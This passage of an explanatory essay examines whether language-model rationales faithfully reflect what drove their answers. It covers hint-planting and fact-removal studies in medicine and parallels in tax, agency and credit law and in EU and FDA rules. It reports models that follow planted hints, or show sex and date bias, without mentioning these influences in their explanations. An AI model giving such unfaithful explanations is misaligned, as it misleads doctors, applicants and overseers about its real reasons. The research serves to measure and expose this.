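*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that most later work uses. Soundness is a third property, which a grader judges by comparing the rationale with the patient's notes and with medical knowledge. Judging faithfulness requires comparing the rationale with what happened inside the model. A rationale can be sound but unfaithful, like the hinted one, or faithful but unsound, as the invented-test one could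 be.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Nor should the measure depend on whether the answer was right, since a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the explanations that looked better and make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't show how the system reached its answers.

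Testing whether the stated reasons drove the answer requires experiments on the model. Most researchers either add a hint to the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions it, or change a fact that the rationale cites and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor favours B, and the model now answers B. The remark probably caused the switch, so a complete and faithful rationale should mention it. The usual score is:

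acknowledgement rate = rationales that mention the hint ÷ answers that switched to the hinted option

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased models by arranging the answers to example questions in a pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention why.

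The pattern trick has since become much less effective. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical examination questions. The right answer in the examples was always option B. When the right answer to the real question was a different option, the models picked B only 1% or 2% of the time.

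The models still followed a blunt hint most of the time. When the prompt ended with a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases where it followed it, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Following the hint and not mentioning it are separate faults. A model could reasonably take a flat statement from the user as an instruction, but a doctor reading the explanation would still need to know about the hint.

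Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that models trained to reason at length do better on this test, mentioning such cues significantly more often than other models. The rates can still be low. According to Young, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by the kind of hint. Models mentioned an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%.

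These percentages depend on the test and the grading method as well as the model. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

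Some rationales may also have left out the hint because it didn't affect the answer. Only 650 of 5,976 answers switched to the hinted option when the prompt included the remark about an earlier conversation. If 6% of answers would have changed after any small rewording, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, about 120 of the 650 switches had nothing to do with the hint. A faithful rationale wouldn't mention the hint in those cases.

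Where a model acknowledges a hint also matters to a doctor. Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer that the user reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of responses influenced by a hint mentioned it only in the working text, and 11.8% didn't mention it at all. Young describes a similar gap as suppression, but the prompts in that study asked for a single option, so some final answers may have been too short to mention the hint. In either case, doctors don't see the acknowledgement if their hospital shows them only the final answer.

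*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a rationale that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of these chains of thought had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

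Three small models also made repeated attempts. When given a professor's hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases. A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of attempts would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The rate for a single attempt is more relevant to a doctor, who usually reads one response.

Model graders can also leave out what influenced their marks when they explain them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose the better of two texts, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). On factual questions, swapping the labels changed by 30 percentage points how often GPT-4o chose the first text, but its stated reasons never mentioned the dates. Reading a model grader's comments is therefore a poor way to check it for bias.

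### Removing or changing a fact

A hint test covers only the hint. It can't show whether the details the rationale does cite (the calf, the pulse and the surgery) affected the answer. To test that, a researcher has to change those details in the case.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

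Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the reasons models gave for their medical answers drove those answers. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, quoted the phrase in the question that supported it. The researchers then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in existing rubrics and this study as the closest thing to a partial solution.

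Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT, however, their figures imply that removals harmed more answers than they improved. It started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by about 2 points on average after a removal. A removal repaired roughly 33% of the wrong answers and spoiled only roughly 5% of the right ones, but because so few answers were wrong, that amounts to about 2.6 answers repaired and 4.6 spoiled.

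### Six models and 150 questions

The largest claims for this method in medicine come from a study published in September 2026. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 licensing-examination questions to GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models, none of them a leading model by then. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked again, counting a concept as causal if the answer changed:

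score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts

The reported pass rate for cited concepts was only 23.3%, although the breakdowns by model and by correctness both imply 25%. Symptoms passed least often (19.2%) and anatomical findings most often (31.8%). The average score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398), and this held for every model. Scores were also lower on easy questions and when a model gave the same answer consistently (a rank correlation of −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited.

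Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models can all mislead. In their view, models learn shortcuts that work on examinations and then write a plausible clinical story. They recommend treating explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning".

That is sensible advice, but the figures don't support the account behind it very well. The 8.8% is the number of concepts the models shared divided by the number of different concepts that either cited, so two models that each cite five concepts and share three would score 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. The researchers also compared each model with itself on repeated runs of the same question, and the overlap was only 3% to 13%, averaging 7%. Different models therefore overlapped about as much as one model did with itself.

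The full text of each model's reasoning stayed fairly similar from run to run (0.66 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is identical). The overlap measure probably missed this similarity because it treats "cardiac anomalies" and "a single great vessel" as different concepts. It is therefore weak evidence of whether two models that agree on an answer have different reasons for it.

### When several reasons are each enough

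The low scores have a more basic problem. Suppose this time that the patient with headaches, a tremor and palpitations really has all three conditions, and that each is bad enough to justify propranolol on its own. One model prescribes the drug because of all three and explains this faithfully. Another gives the same explanation but always prescribes whatever the referral letter suggests, which here is propranolol.

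| Conditions left in the case | Model that uses all three | Model that follows the letter |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Propranolol | Propranolol |
| Any two | Propranolol | Propranolol |
| Any one | Propranolol | Propranolol |
| None | No propranolol | Propranolol |

Removing one condition never changes the prescription, so both models score 0 out of 3 and the test can't distinguish the faithful model from the unfaithful one.

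Removing reasons one at a time can give a faithful explanation a low score even when no single reason is sufficient on its own. A simple program that adds up Wells points and prints the sum is faithful by design. The hip patient has 6 points, and the threshold is 4. Removing the leg signs leaves 3 points and changes the recommendation, but removing either the pulse or the surgery leaves 4.5 and doesn't, so the program scores 1 out of 3. If a doctor also enters the 3 points for thinking embolism the most likely diagnosis, the total is 9. Removing any one reason then leaves at least 6 points, so the program scores 0 out of 4.

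Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that removal tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. In the two medical studies, Afolabi and colleagues call their 10% a lower bound because of this assumption, and Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among their limitations.

Redundancy could also explain why correct answers scored lower. A textbook case usually contains several findings that point the same way, so it is easy to get right and no single finding is essential. One model, MiniMax, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. A shortcut would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

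### Answers that change by chance

A language model may change its answer when it is simply asked the same question again, and a removal test counts that change as an effect of the removal. Correcting for this requires a baseline, the rate at which answers change when nothing relevant is missing. Bolla and colleagues do not describe or subtract a baseline, but two of their other results can stand in for one. They asked each unaltered question ten times, and they asked three paraphrased versions meant to keep every clinical detail. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

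| Model | One cited concept removed | Same question again (minimum) | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 8 | 16 |
| GLM-4.7 | 28 | 17 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33 | 8 | 14 |
| MiniMax | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| MedGemma | 23 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenBioLLM | 28 | 27 | 51 |
| Average | 25 | 12 | 23 |

On average, paraphrasing a question changed the answer almost as often as removing a concept the model had cited, and for three of the six models, paraphrasing changed it more often. The paraphrase baseline is probably too high, because a paraphrase alters more words than a single deletion and the model that wrote the paraphrases may have accidentally changed some details. The repeated runs may not match the removal test either, since the researchers report the randomness setting only for the repeated runs. Still, chance could plausibly account for half of the average score.

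Chance also affects right and wrong answers differently. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to be wrong and more likely to change its mind. Suppose that removing a concept has a real effect 15% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose also that 7% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones would have changed anyway:

- right answers: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.07 = 0.21
- wrong answers: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.29 = 0.40

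These are almost exactly the published scores, with no difference in faithfulness. The assumed chance rates are also realistic, since they average 11.5% across the study's 716 correct and 184 incorrect answers, close to the 12% minimum in the table. The same mechanism would make consistent models look unfaithful, because a model that never changes its answer by chance doesn't get the points that such changes add to other models' scores.

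In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60 on a question about a newborn because three of its five cited concepts counted as causal. Two of the three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were conclusions the model drew. The case as printed doesn't mention them, so there was nothing in it to remove. Low parathyroid hormone was one of the answer options, but deleting that would have deleted the model's own answer. On the same question, one of the three paraphrases also changed the answer.

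Redundancy makes the study's scores too low and chance makes them too high, by amounts that nobody has measured. The study therefore doesn't establish that three-quarters of the cited concepts had no influence on the answers, or that correct answers have less faithful explanations.

### Better removal tests

Chance is the easier problem to fix. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of every targeted change with that of a harmless one, such as a paraphrase. To check that this comparison could still detect a real effect, the researchers swapped the words for a patient's sex and asked whether the patient was male. The larger model's answers flipped 96% of the time and the smaller model's 87%, both far above the paraphrase baseline.

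If a fraction *c* of answers change by chance and a fraction *s* change after a removal, a rough correction is:

corrected score = (*s* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

With the minimum chance rates in the table, MedGemma's score falls from 0.23 to 0.20, and OpenBioLLM's falls from 0.28 to 0.01, which moves it from joint second among the six models to last.

Matton and colleagues handle chance more thoroughly by comparing distributions of answers. Another language model lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question without one of them. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the old one:

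effect = Σ (new share of each answer) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If removing the leg signs cut the share of responses recommending a scan from 95% to 70%, with the rest recommending a D-dimer test, the effect would be 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.95) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.05), or about 0.32. Querying the model once before the removal and once after would usually not show this change, because the scan is still the most common answer.

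The researchers also count how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these counts and the concepts' influence on the answers, so it is high when explanations cite the influential concepts and leave out the others. A statistical model pools information across questions to make the estimates steadier.

On 30 medical questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranking means little because the uncertainty intervals overlap so much (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude). Individual cases are more informative. In one, a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, and never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

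This method still removes one concept at a time. For the propranolol patient, removing any one of the three conditions would have no effect on the answer, yet every explanation would mention all three, which looks like severe unfaithfulness. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several at once.

One way to do that is to test every combination. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is calculated by adding the findings back in every possible order and crediting whichever one changes the answer. For the model that uses all three conditions, each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. For the model that follows the letter, none gets any credit. *TempShap* (2026) compares the two approaches in forecasting, using two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a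 time credited the pair with about half of its joint value, while a Shapley method credited nearly all of it.

The drawback is the number of queries. Five cited findings can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so asking about each combination ten times takes 320 queries per question. A test that needs fewer queries would remove all the cited findings together and compare the effect with that of removing a similar amount of uncited text. It would detect the model that follows the letter, but it couldn't show which cited findings mattered.

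*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a similar test of a medical system that looks up evidence before it answers. When all the evidence was replaced with irrelevant text, a version trained only on whether its answers were right lost 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, while a version also trained to be faithful lost 16.6. The first version may have been able to answer many of the questions without the evidence, which is another kind of redundancy. But if its rationale gave the evidence as the reason for such an answer, it would mislead readers about what the answer depended on.

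Researchers can also ask the model what would have changed its answer, and then make that change. For the propranolol patient, a faithful reply would be that all three conditions must be absent, so the test works even though the conditions are redundant. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their answers, with a gain of about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

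### Does an acceptable rationale have to be faithful?

There is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the stated reasons drove the answer. The Wells rationale and the hinted rationale are the same text, so a doctor who has confirmed the swollen calf, added up the points and read the guideline has good reason to order the scan, whichever response the hospital's system displayed. Mathematicians likewise check a proof line by line without asking how its author found it. People's explanations wouldn't pass a strict test of this either. The gastroenterologists in Coderre and colleagues' study explained their diagnoses only after answering every question, and nobody could tell which explanations were accurate memories.

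However, a reader can check only what the rationale contains. If a model has already produced an answer, its rationale may include only the facts that favour that answer. Every sentence about the calf and the pulse may be true, but the rationale may omit the patient's failing kidneys, which could affect whether to use contrast dye. A doctor can find the omission by going through the notes, but that involves much of the work the rationale was supposed to save.

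The stronger argument for requiring faithfulness is that faithful rationales could help doctors prevent errors with later patients. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's next 1,000 cases contain a colleague's mistaken suggestion, and that the model follows such suggestions 80% of the time, about the rate that Afolabi and colleagues found for wrong hints. Following them will cause 16 errors. If the model's rationales mentioned the suggestions it was following, doctors could notice the habit in cases where the colleague happened to be right. Sound rationales that mention only Wells points would not reveal it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry similarly about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

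How much a rationale reveals about the model's next answer is something researchers can measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict how another model would answer a slightly different case, such as a heart patient with one or two details changed. The predictors tried with and without the model's explanation of its original answer:

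gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. This test is also less affected by redundancy than one that removes a single fact, because the altered cases came from real data and could differ in two features at once.

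So explanations carry some information about future behaviour, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed similar or smaller drops. Explanations from a model that had no part in producing the answer therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning what a competent model would consider relevant to the case. The remaining tenth is the best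 evidence that a model's explanation of its own answer contains information that another model's explanation lacks.

A rationale can therefore justify a decision about one patient without being faithful, provided that someone can check its facts and look for what it omits. It does need to be faithful if the hospital treats it as a report of how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since no explanation captures the whole process. A hospital could then ask whether a model's explanations are faithful enough for the purpose. Graders should mark the hinted rationale separately for each use, because it deserves full marks as an argument for scanning the hip patient but none as an account of why the model recommended the scan.

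## Law, credit and other decisions that must be justified

Courts often review decisions that are right but rest on a wrong reason. US courts let some of these decisions stand and send others back, depending mainly on whose job it was to make them.

### A correct tax bill with a wrong reason

In 1929 a shareholder named Gowran received preferred shares as a dividend from a manufacturing company. Three months later the company bought them back for $53,371.50. The US tax authority treated the whole sum as ordinary income and billed him for another $5,831.67.

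In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a tax bill for a third reason after two earlier ones had been rejected. The tax authority first argued that the company had redeemed shares Gowran received as a dividend, which would have made the payment for them a taxable dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that argument but upheld the bill because the share dividend itself was taxable, having changed Gowran's stake in the company. The Supreme Court found this reason wrong too, because Congress had exempted all stock dividends from tax. It still found the bill correct, because the shares had cost Gowran nothing and everything he received for them was therefore taxable profit.

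Under the rule in this case, an appeal court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it. The rule saves effort because, if the appeal judges can work out the right legal reason themselves, sending the case back would only produce the same result.

But a new reason can make new facts relevant, so the justices let Gowran ask for a chance to present some. An appeal court also can't affirm a decision for a reason that depends on a fact only a jury may decide, unless a jury has decided it.

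### A government order with the wrong reason

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) applies a stricter rule to government agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility company. Meanwhile, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. The plan would have converted these into new shares with a book value of about $1.16 million.

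The SEC accepted that the managers had bought the shares openly and at a fair price. It still made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest because, it said, established court decisions forbade such purchases. The justices found that those decisions did not forbid them.

By then the SEC had a better argument. It told the justices that, in its long experience, managers had too much control over the timing and terms of reorganisations to trade safely. The justices agreed that this might entitle the SEC to restrict trading, but they could not uphold the order because the SEC hadn't given that reason when making it.

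The rule has two purposes. First, it leaves the judgement of what was fair to investors with the SEC, which Congress had asked to make it. Judges who upheld the order on a policy the SEC had never adopted would be making that judgement themselves. Second, it lets judges know what a decision was based on, which they need to review it properly. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a law review article, argues that the rule reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers, and points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws for reasons Congress never stated.

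Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough, and complained that the Court was only making the agency "use more words". He also feared that judges could use demands for detailed findings to impose their own policies. When the case went back, the SEC again refused to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The managers had only delayed their loss by four years, which supports Black's complaint. But the SEC now had to defend a policy of its own, which managers of other companies could read and follow.

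### Applying the two rules to a model's answer

The more important difference between the two cases is whether the reviewer is entitled to supply the missing reason. The distinction between a court and an agency matters less, since the Board of Tax Appeals was formally an agency at the time, although it worked like a court.

Suppose a senior doctor reviews the rationale for the hip patient, sees that the D-dimer result is invented, adds up the Wells points and approves the scan anyway. This follows the rule in Gowran's case and is plainly right for the patient, who shouldn't wait for a scan because a model gave a bad reason. But if the hospital is deciding whether doctors can rely on the model's explanations, the SEC rule fits better, and the response should fail even if the doctor could easily repair it.

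Under the SEC rule, a contested rationale can also be acceptable. Judges may not overturn an agency's policy judgement just because they would have made a different one. A grader who followed this principle would ask whether a competent doctor could defend the judgement rationale. The grader would not have to agree with its assessment of the D-dimer test.

However, the rule doesn't test faithfulness. Judges usually look at the reasons on record and don't investigate what officials were really thinking, so the hinted rationale would normally pass. An exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The government had said it needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the Court concluded from the evidence that this reason was contrived.

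### The reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have a duty closer to faithfulness. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The reasons help expose discrimination and let applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time.

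Suppose a lender uses a points system to decide on loans and a language model to write the refusal letters. An applicant needs 60 points and gets 50:

| Factor | Maximum | This applicant | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| Debt compared with income | 25 | 10 | 17 | 19 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
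| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 61 | 75 |

The letter gives "insufficient time in current job" as the reason. The applicant then borrows the money from another lender and defaults within a year.

Outcome-only scoring would count the refusal as correct, but the letter gives the wrong reason for it. Full points for time in the job would have raised the applicant's total only to 54. Someone who believed the letter might wait two years, reapply and be refused again. Full points for debt would have raised the total to 65, so naming debt would have given the applicant something useful to work on.

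The default is also weaker evidence for the refusal than it seems. If the lender earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,500 on a default, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. If 20% of applicants with 50 points default, the lender should refuse them all, even though 80% would have repaid. Anyone who judged each refusal by what happened later would call most of them mistakes. The lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because it doesn't see how refused applicants handle loans from other companies.

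Even a simple points system can produce more than one set of principal reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare an applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, among other methods. Compared with people who barely passed, this applicant lost the most points on debt (7) and recent applications (3). Compared with all applicants, the biggest losses were on payment history (12) and debt (9). Two lenders could therefore comply while listing different pairs of reasons. Neither method would pick time in the job, where the applicant did at least as well as the average. The commentary thus allows more than one explanation but not a false one, as a good set of accepted routes should.

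### Current US guidance on algorithmic lending

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed how this duty applies to credit decisions based on complex algorithms, but the bureau withdrew it on May 12, 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, advising that lenders who use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

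The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on either circular. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters. The most important change ends the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, and two organisations challenged them in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

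A lender can accurately state its reason for refusing credit even when that reason is a bad one. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that lenders' use of rent and employment records can serve as a proxy for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a lender refused an applicant because of their rental history, a letter saying so would be faithful, but it wouldn't show that the lender ought to use rental history. The same month, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

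Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027, when banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would help an applicant find errors such as a missed payment that never happened, the credit equivalent of an invented blood test, but it wouldn't by itself show which data led to the refusal.

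### A €10 phone contract in Austria

European law also requires the real reasons for a decision. The main case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her a score that rated her credit very good.

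The explanation therefore contradicted the decision. The judges held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the company's real assessment differed from the score it sent her, it had to explain how it had reached that assessment.

The explanation must also be short and clear. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it to challenge the decision. The judges suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The loan applicant, for example, could be told that full points for debt would have led to approval, but full points for time in the job would not have.

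This works less well when a refusal has several reasons, each sufficient on its own. An applicant with 30 points on the same scale might fail even with full points on any one factor. A lender that changed one factor at a time would then find that no single change reversed the refusal, the same problem that affected removal tests on medical rationales. The lender would have to describe a combination of changes that would lead to approval.

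A clear explanation can also be false, and the customer may have no way to tell. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her and the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers. Comparing these would have helped show whether the company had used the method it described. The EU judges didn't adopt this list, but they required companies that claim trade secrecy to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This at least gives someone with access to the system a chance to check the explanation.

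### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a wider right that also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

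Such a person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

This kind of explanation differs from a model's rationale. A bank might have to say that a model produced a risk estimate and a loan officer then gave it more weight than the applicant's savings. The model can't explain this because it has no information about what the officer did. Grading the model's rationale would therefore do little to show whether the bank had met this duty.

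The right under Article 86 also covers only some medical systems. The high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients, but the right does not cover a diagnostic system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for something closer to a checkable argument. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026, explains when software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let doctors independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet all the conditions counts as a device.

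The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how it works and how they tested it, and show how its logic applies to the individual patient. It also recommends that the software point out missing data. These recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

Two of the FDA's examples show how an apparently reasonable product can fail. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers say they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but they don't adequately disclose what information it takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

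A sound rationale from a language model could meet some of these requirements. The Wells rationale lets a doctor check the findings, the arithmetic and the threshold. The hinted rationale would allow the same checks but omit what had most influenced the recommendation. The FDA describes in detail what software should show doctors, but doesn't set out an experiment to test whether the stated influences are the real ones.

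Software that recommends a scan for the hip patient might not be exempt even if its rationale is perfect. The FDA doesn't think the condition can be met when a decision is critical and urgent, because the doctor probably won't have time to review the reasons. A suspected embolism could easily count as urgent. The FDA also warns that people rely too readily on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure.

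The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for views on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Tests of legal and financial reasoning

Benchmarks in law and finance have also begun to grade reasons. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni, Merane and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 university law exams in English and German, with 2,841 open and 2,045 multiple-choice questions. The open questions come with reference answers and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which legal issues to spot, which rules to recall and how to apply them. Several language models grade the responses, and Fan and colleagues report that the models' marks agree closely with those of legal experts.

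As with the model grader for MedThink-Bench, close agreement doesn't show that other experts would have written the same reference.

Gowran's tax bill would make a good test question. Three models might all answer that the full $53,371.50 was taxable, but for different reasons: (1) the company had redeemed the shares, (2) the dividend had changed his stake, or (3) the shares had cost him nothing. Outcome-only scoring would give all three full marks, but only the third reason would match a reference based on the Supreme Court's judgment. Before December 1937, however, a competent lawyer could have defended the second reason, since the Board of Tax Appeals had adopted it. A legal reference rationale therefore needs a date and a jurisdiction as well as an author.

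*PRBench* (2025), from the AI data company Scale AI, uses rubrics instead of reference answers. Its 1,100 law and finance tasks have 19,356 criteria, about 18 per task. The 182 professionals who contributed had law degrees, financial analyst qualifications or at least six years' experience, and other experts independently checked the criteria. On the harder tasks, the best scores at publication were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. Common faults included inaccurate judgements, incomplete reasoning and not showing how the model had reached its conclusion.

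Independent checks can remove bad criteria, but they have the same limit as the agreement figures for *LEXam*. A second lawyer may accept every criterion on a list and still think the list omits the best argument.

Neither benchmark lets us cleanly compare the quality of a model's reasons with the accuracy of its answers. In *LEXam*, the multiple-choice and open questions are different questions, so a model could do better on one set because it was easier. Many of the tasks in *PRBench* have no single correct answer, and its overall score combines conclusions with reasons. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the right conclusion and 40 for the reasoning. A score of 0.60 could mean the right conclusion with half of the reasoning points, or the wrong conclusion with three-quarters of them. Publishing the two parts separately would distinguish these cases.

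## Whether rationale scores predict performance on new cases

A borrower who is refused a loan has a right to the true reason, whether or not it helps predict how the model will do on new cases. But a hospital choosing between two models already knows how accurate they were on a set of test cases. Paying doctors to grade the rationales too makes sense mainly if the grades help predict how the models will do with the hospital's own patients.

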